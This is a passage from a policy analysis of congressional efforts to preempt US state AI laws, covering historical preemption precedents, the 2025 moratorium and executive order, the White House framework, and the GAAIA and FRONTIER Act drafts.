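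The airline act has proved wider in reach than Bullock suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes how the Supreme Court gave its preemption clause an "expansive" scope. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, the Court stopped states from using consumer protection law against deceptive fare advertisements. In *American Airlines v. Wolens*, it threw out frequent flyers' claims under an Illinois consumer fraud law but let their contract claims proceed. In 2022, 38 state attorneys general asked Congress to let states enforce consumer protection laws against airlines. The AI moratorium, by contrast, exempted generally applicable laws such as these. The airline cases weaken Bullock's example but support his broader worry, because Congress could not easily have predicted how far a short clause would reach.

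Regulatory authority over electricity took much longer to settle. When electricity first reached American homes in the 1880s, power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. By then alternating current was making long-distance transmission possible, and courts eventually struck down state rules on interstate sales. Congress responded with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Bullock asks readers to imagine a moratorium early in this process, with the federal government left to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines. The example shows why nobody could have drawn the line between federal and state authority in 1890. It is a weaker example of preemption,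 since the courts had struck down much of the state law before Congress acted.

His example of broad preemption is medical devices, for which federal law bars states from setting requirements that differ from the federal ones. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an enormous body of rules that apply instead. Similarly, courts have held that the Atomic Energy Act displaces state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, as well as state laws motivated by fear of radiation, but many other state laws on the plants survive.

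| Federal measure | State law displaced | Federal rule in its place | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, 1935 | Rules on interstate wholesale power sales | Regulation by a federal commission | No end date |
| Atomic Energy Act | Rules on plant construction, operation and radiation safety | Federal licensing and inspection | No end date |
| Medical device law, 1976 | Requirements that differ from federal ones | FDA regulation | No end date |
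| Airline Deregulation Act, 1978 | Laws relating to rates, routes or services | Much lighter federal regulation | No end date |
| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | Barriers to entry, such as exclusive franchises | Federal competition rules | No end date |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | New access taxes; multiple or discriminatory taxes | None | Three years, later permanent |
| Space launch amendments, 2004 | None | Pause on most federal occupant-safety rules | Eight years, extended to 2028 |
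| House AI moratorium, 2025 (failed) | Most AI-specific laws | None | Ten years |

Bullock calls the moratorium unprecedented because it combined broad preemption with no federal replacement. Congress has preempted state law narrowly without a replacement, as with internet taxes, and broadly with one, as with medical devices. None of these statutes removed state law for a whole technology without replacing it.

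He overstates the argument when he says that preemption "invariably" came after the federal government had decided how to regulate. He treats the internet tax ban as a deliberate decision that neither level of government should act, but the ban's three-year limit and the new commission suggest that Congress was still undecided in 1998.

### Four rules and Ball's proposal

Bullock drew four rules from this history:

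- Preemption should match the federal policy that comes with it. A federal law on transparency at frontier labs could displace state transparency laws, but should not touch state rules on self-driving cars.
- It should cover fairly narrow categories of state law that Congress already understands.
- Congress should deregulate only where it has deliberately decided that an area needs no rules. Most of the moratorium's supporters had instead promised a federal framework later.
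- It should leave room for revision, which for AI probably means expiring after two or three years at most.

He tried them on a draft that Dean Ball had recently published. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would create two federal duties. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years would have to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Developers with 25 million or more monthly users, whose products minors might use, would have to publish a document describing how they intend their models to behave. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both duties, which would not expire.

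In exchange, states could not place new obligations on AI developers for three years in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The ban would cover only laws that regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models.

Bullock declined to say whether this was a good trade but thought the draft struck "approximately the correct balance". The draft named the laws it would displace and set a fixed end date for the ban. He still worried that three years might be too long, since ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier. Under GAAIA, the 2026 House draft, the ban on state laws regulating model development would also last three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

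His one firm objection was that "mental health" was too broad. He guessed that Ball had meant laws on AI therapy. But the draft defines the category as harm to psychological well-being from an AI system's design, operation or use, and gives compulsive use and self-harm as examples, so Ball seems to have meant chatbots in general.

In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter post introducing the draft, Ball explained that states could still regulate how mental-health professionals use AI. Regulating deployment is harder to distinguish from regulating training when the same company builds and operates a chatbot. A rule on how a chatbot must respond to a suicidal user might do either or both. The companion chatbot laws that 14 states enacted in early 2026 would have raised this problem immediately.

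Ball's draft does less well on the two rules that Bullock didn't press. Its federal duties correspond to the disclosure category and partly to the mental health one, because companies would have to publish what they do to protect minors from self-harm, but nothing in it replaces state rules on pricing or discrimination. Ball could answer that this is deliberate, since he believes the common law and general statutes can handle most harms for now. But he admitted that it is "hard to know what to preempt" before deciding what the federal government wants to do. A three-year pause to think about discrimination law may be reasonable, but by Bullock's standard it isn't a considered decision to deregulate.

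### The Carnegie study

The Carnegie Endowment study *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reached similar conclusions two months before Bullock. It found that Congress usually supplies a federal rule when it preempts state law, rarely takes over a whole policy area, and adjusts the boundary between federal and state authority over time. Bullock cites the study and uses some of the same cases, so it is only a partial check on his conclusions. The study's most informative cases are the ones he did not use, which mostly concern timing.

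Food labelling is a good example of a bargain over preemption. In the late 1980s, many states were considering labelling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared that federal rules would be weak. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers asked for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but allowed only California to apply for waivers.

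Congress moved fastest on genetically modified food. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that displaced it. No other state had such a law in force, but about half had bills or ballot measures pending.

Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded from cases like these that the best time to preempt is after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. That gives some support to Obernolte's fear that states grow attached to their own frameworks, but less to the moratorium, because in September 2025 they found that conflicting state rules on AI development were still only a possibility. They thought the case for federal action was strongest in model development, starting with transparency and national security.

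Since then, California, New York and Illinois have come close to setting a national rule on frontier safety. But the study's test for overriding an outlier state also requires that the state's rule be seriously flawed. Hyperdimensional notes that many large AI companies ended up supporting California's transparency law, which makes it difficult to argue that the law is seriously flawed. Their support also means there is less of the industry pressure that was behind the food and car statutes.

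These cases can't show what would have happened under different rules. Electricity and aviation flourished under divided authority, but they might have spread faster with earlier federal rules. Any technology that state laws stopped early would probably be missing from lists like this one. Congress's past practice was also not necessarily wise. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for slowing innovation, so companies that want a single regulator may regret getting one.

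The lesson also depends on the cases chosen, since preemption would look much worse in a history of banking than in a history of airlines. The Regulatory Review's *In Defense of Regulatory Federalism* warns against aggressive federal preemption with an example from before the 2008 financial crisis, when state regulators were trying to police abusive lending.

Bullock's best argument is about foresight, and it doesn't depend on how many precedents he can find. A few years after the first powered flight, nobody could have sensibly decided who should regulate airport noise, because jets and modern airports didn't exist yet. If AI creates problems that are just as hard to foresee, Congress will divide authority badly however carefully it drafts the law.

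### Lock-in, gridlock and speed

Bullock accepts that early regulation can become locked in, because companies build their products around a rule, which then survives long after people recognise it as a mistake. He concedes that this strengthens the case for preempting early. But Colorado replaced its AI act before the act took effect, so even a prominent state law can be reversed. Federal preemption can also become locked in, as the internet tax ban did, and a federal mistake affects every state.

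Gridlock is a more serious problem for Bullock's method, which requires Congress to return to AI repeatedly. A polarised Congress may not do that. If it is likely to pass only one major AI law in the next decade, supporters of preemption have a good reason to make that law broad. But gridlock would also make a bad law hard to repair. Bullock adds that banning state laws first would give Congress less reason to write federal ones, since the industry would already have what it wanted.

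An expiry date on a ban helps, because states regain their powers without a vote in Congress. But Congress can extend a ban without much thought. It put several extensions of the internet tax ban into spending bills, and one extension lasted 11 days.

The pace of AI makes the older cases less useful to both sides. About fifty years passed between the first electrified homes and the Federal Power Act, and AI may change too quickly for that kind of trial and error, or for anyone to trust a ten-year ban. Legislatures can sometimes act within a couple of years, as Congress did over Vermont's labels.

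But many of the lessons in these histories came from disasters. Congress created the federal aviation agency after a series of fatal collisions, and reactor accidents helped lead to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If a frontier model could cause a catastrophe, waiting for the first one to learn which rules are needed would be a very bad approach. That risk is a good reason to depart from precedent, but it supports early federal safety rules much more than an early ban on state rules.

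## What the legal texts after the moratorium would do

After the Senate struck the moratorium, Republican leaders tried to add a new version to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 26 November 2025 Representative Doris Matsui's office (2025) sent both parties' leaders a letter opposing the plan, and Republicans dropped it soon afterwards. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then acted without Congress.

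### The executive order of December 2025

Trump's order of 11 December could not itself preempt state AI laws. The Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order instructs the executive branch and can override state law only where Congress has given the president that power. No statute gave him that power over AI, and Congress had twice failed to pass one that year. The order relied instead on lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies, according to Lawfare's summary, Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025).

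Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with his goal of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The task force would still have to show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution, because a president's policy goal is not a ground for striking down a state law. He also told the commerce secretary to review state AI laws and flag any that make models alter truthful outputs or force disclosures that violate the First Amendment.

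The order also revived the broadband condition that the Senate had removed. The commerce secretary was to issue a notice making states with onerous AI laws ineligible for BEAD funds, and other agencies were to look for grants that could carry similar conditions. Congress can put conditions on money it gives the states, but the Supreme Court requires it to state them clearly, and an agency can add only those that the statute allows. The law that created BEAD has no condition about AI regulation. A state would have a good case against the condition, but it might still drop an AI law rather than spend years in court over its broadband money.

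Two regulators also received instructions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Federal regulations can preempt state laws, but only within the powers Congress has given the agency, and the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio. Chatbots reach their users over those networks, but if that were enough to give the FCC authority over them, it would have authority over every other online service too.

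The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was to target state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory seems to be that a company obeying such a law would deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. Even if a court accepted this theory, it would apply only to state laws that require untruthful answers, which SB 53 does not.

Finally, Trump asked his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress, but told them not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or state procurement. According to Arroyo, this exemption covered only the proposal, so the task force could still have sued over a child-safety law.

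In a rapid-response episode of *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and colleagues discussed the order and the split between Silicon Valley Republicans and the party's populists. Democrats were more united against the order. In March 2026, Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced a bill to repeal it so that states would not lose federal funds over their AI laws, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office.

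### The constitutional case against state AI laws

Without a preemption statute, the task force's broadest argument is the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated. They strike down state laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

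Frazier points out that labs do not train a separate model for each state. This is the best factual basis for a challenge, because it suggests that California is in effect legislating for Ohio.

The pork industry made nearly the same argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) and lost. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. Producers said they could not practically separate that pork from the rest, and that farms across the country would therefore have to change. The Supreme Court refused to recognise a general rule against state laws that control business outside the state. The justices disagreed about the *Pike* balancing test, but most of them kept it.

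A challenger would therefore need to show either favouritism or an excessive burden. Favouritism is hard to find in SB 53, since California is home to most of the companies it regulates. The burden argument is more promising against a law that forces retraining, because a lab can't easily separate part of a training run for California the way a farmer can, at a price, keep some pigs apart. But SB 53 doesn't force retraining, and the lack of cost figures would make an excessive burden hard to prove. Current doctrine favours the states, though Justice Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that laws like California's pork law might raise problems under other clauses of the Constitution.

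Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* argues instead from history, citing eighteenth-century officials who accepted a duty to serve the general welfare, not just the welfare of people in "economically-dominant states". That may be a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it doesn't give a court grounds to strike down a California law.

A suit against Colorado's AI act might have tested some of this. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that the Justice Department intervened against the act and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later the court blocked enforcement completely, and legislators later replaced the act. Since the state had already agreed to a pause, the court's order is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. But the suit may have helped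 to change the law without a final ruling against it, and the task force would probably have most of its effect this way.

### The White House framework

The White House published the proposal Trump had asked for on 20 March 2026. It was three pages long, with a little over 30 recommendations to Congress, and both House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Cruz supported it. Writing in Lawfare, Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, went through the three kinds of regulation it would take away from the states:

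- Regulating AI development. Kraus thought SB 53's published safety plans were more exposed than its incident reports, which also concern models already in use.
- Penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Colorado's original act came close to this, because it made developers protect people from discrimination in the uses they intended or had contracted for.
- Unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Under the same Colorado act, a company that used AI in hiring would have needed yearly impact assessments, while a company that relied on people would not.

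Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, suggested that the third item would also cover state bans on AI in particular professions, in response to a New York bill on chatbots that give, for example, legal advice. That reading stretches the wording. Humans already need a licence to practise therapy, so when Nevada and Illinois extended the ban on unlicensed practice to chatbots, they did not burden something that would be lawful without AI. Kraus noted that neither state gives a chatbot any way to obtain a licence, which is a fairer complaint.

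States would keep three powers. They could decide where AI infrastructure goes, through zoning and similar laws. They could set rules for their own purchase and use of AI, including in policing and schools. They could also enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

Kraus found this last exemption hard to interpret. Lawyers sometimes use "general applicability" for laws that cover a subject without singling it out. On that reading, a state could use its ordinary criminal law against AI-generated images of child abuse, but Congress could displace a law written for companion chatbots. The framework's example, a ban on such images "even where such material is generated by AI", supports this reading. But the reading fits poorly with Trump's order, which had told his advisers to spare state AI laws on child safety, because a state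 AI law would normally single out AI.

The infrastructure exemption may also be narrow. It covers laws that "determine the placement" of data centres, and Kraus thought the White House might treat other data-centre laws as regulating AI development.

Federal rules would replace only some of what the states lost. The White House asked Congress to protect children by requiring age checks and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and by giving parents more control. It asked only that national security agencies learn to understand frontier models and plan for their risks, and it opposed any new federal body to regulate AI. California could therefore have lost its safety-plan requirement without a comparable federal rule to replace it, contrary to Bullock's rule that preemption should match the federal policy that comes with it.

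### What GAAIA offered in exchange

GAAIA came much closer to a real exchange. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, persuaded her.

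Large frontier developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed outside auditors within a year. Frontier developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day for a continuing violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

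In *Congress Should Do Something*, first published by Lawfare, Bullock (2026) called GAAIA's framework for frontier safety the best federal one yet proposed and argued that it would do more than copy the state laws. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short and very general safety plan, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under GAAIA, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. Illinois will require audits, but AI companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the standards for the work are vague, so auditors will have a reason to compete by being lenient. GAAIA would license auditors and regulate their conflicts of interest.

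Bullock also saw gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law, although legal AI development could also be dangerous. It also didn't make clear whether a company would have to fix the problems its auditor found. Trahan's office signalled that it might correct both.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning a model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce generally applicable laws.

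### How a court might read "specifically regulating"

No existing preemption statute uses GAAIA's phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock placed it between a broader and a narrower phrase that courts already know. A ban on state laws "relating to" a subject covers almost anything connected with it. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on junk email, preempts a state law only if it "expressly" regulates the subject, which a court can check by reading the state law. Bullock expected courts applying GAAIA to look at how a state law works in practice. He thought they would probably block any law that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it develops models, even if the law claimed to regulate deployment.

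He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), another case about pigs in California. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from animals too ill or weak to walk. The Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", reasoning that otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on sales. A state could try the same with AI by banning the sale of any model that had not gone through a particular kind of training.

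*Harris* and *Ross* both involved a California ban on sales. California lost in *Harris* because the meat packers could invoke a preemption clause, and won in *Ross*, where the pork producers had only the dormant Commerce Clause. GAAIA would give AI developers a preemption clause to invoke, so it would threaten state laws much more than the executive order does.

But *Harris* doesn't settle how a court would read GAAIA. As Bullock acknowledged, the clause in the meat statute was broader. It also lacked a word like GAAIA's "specifically", which a court could read as protecting laws that affect development only indirectly.

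Lori Trahan's office gave a narrower account of the effect on state law in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It said GAAIA would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The bill would also preempt California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated media. Roll Call noted that the bill itself makes no distinction for the "federalized" laws. They would lose their force like any other preempted law.

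Bullock thought GAAIA would almost certainly also preempt Colorado's replacement act, some California privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The office's list partly supports his approach. A watermark goes on what a model produces after its release, so if even part of SB 942 regulates development, the test can't just be whether a law mentions training.

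In defense of the trade, the sponsors also pointed out that AB 2013 applies to developers of any size, while GAAIA would limit transparency reports to frontier companies. They argued that the three-year limit would make Congress return to the subject. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan called for a national framework and argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

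On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). At a press conference covered in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime".

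Bullock worried more about the laws GAAIA would prevent than about those it would cancel. He expected AI to become more dangerous and states to respond with stronger laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He also thought it made no political sense to override popular child-safety laws with a bill that had no child-safety rules of its own. For these reasons he judged the draft, as written, worse than nothing. His fear that it would lock in a 2026 framework "indefinitely" seems overstated for a three-year ban, though the internet tax ban also started at three years and was then extended. Even if the ban lasted only three years, those could be the years that matter most.

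Bullock still wanted Congress to repair the draft, because otherwise the executive branch would improvise. On 12 June the administration had used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock took no position on whether this was wise, but thought such decisions needed a proper legal basis. His remedy was "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits for catastrophic risk with federal ones. He expected most AI safety advocates to support that or at least stay neutral.

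### Two state laws under three federal texts

SB 53 and a typical state law on companion chatbots illustrate the differences. The chatbot law in this example requires a notice that the chatbot is not human and measures to keep it from encouraging self-harm in minors. Neither law carries criminal penalties.

| State requirement | House moratorium, 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 | GAAIA draft, June 2026 |
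|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety plan | Barred | Probably barred | Barred, with a similar federal duty |
| SB 53: report safety incidents | Barred | Uncertain | Probably barred, with a similar federal duty |
| Chatbot law: non-human notice | Barred | Uncertain | Probably allowed |
| Chatbot law: self-harm measures | Barred | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The moratorium is the easiest to apply because it covered nearly any rule that singled out AI. Whether the chatbot law would survive under the framework depends mostly on what "general applicability" means. It is uncertain whether incident-reporting requirements would be preempted, because the reports can concern a model already in use. GAAIA's exemption for post-deployment activities raises the same doubt, although its sponsors clearly meant to replace SB 53.

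The self-harm measures are the hardest case under GAAIA. A company could meet the requirement by adding a filter that checks a released chatbot's replies, which looks like deployment. But if only retraining works well enough, Bullock's test would probably block the law. The Future of Privacy Forum agreed that a chatbot law is safer from preemption if it regulates how companies offer the product than if it requires changes to training or design. A judge might therefore have to decide whether filters work well enough before ruling on whether the law is preempted, and the answer could change as the technology does.

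### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan soon narrowed the preemption. On 23 July, they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state law only on the catastrophic risks it addressed, and would leave the states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This was close to what Bullock had asked for. It also won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group whose main objection to GAAIA had been its preemption.

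Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the preemption would start immediately, while the federal audit system would take years to set up. It also objected that the preemption would never expire, unlike GAAIA's, and feared that loose drafting might extend it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The first two objections are serious even for someone who accepts one-to-one preemption, because state laws would be preempted for several years before the federal audit system was ready.

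Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, though she has said the two are still talking.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities.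 Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

All three would set a national minimum, and California or Illinois could still demand more. That would protect the future state laws Bullock was worried about, but companies would still face differing state rules, the problem Obernolte wanted a federal law to solve.

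Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. Axios predicted in June that they would probably start from their party's own AI framework if they won the House, and not necessarily from Trahan's deal with Obernolte. To enact a bill, they would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.
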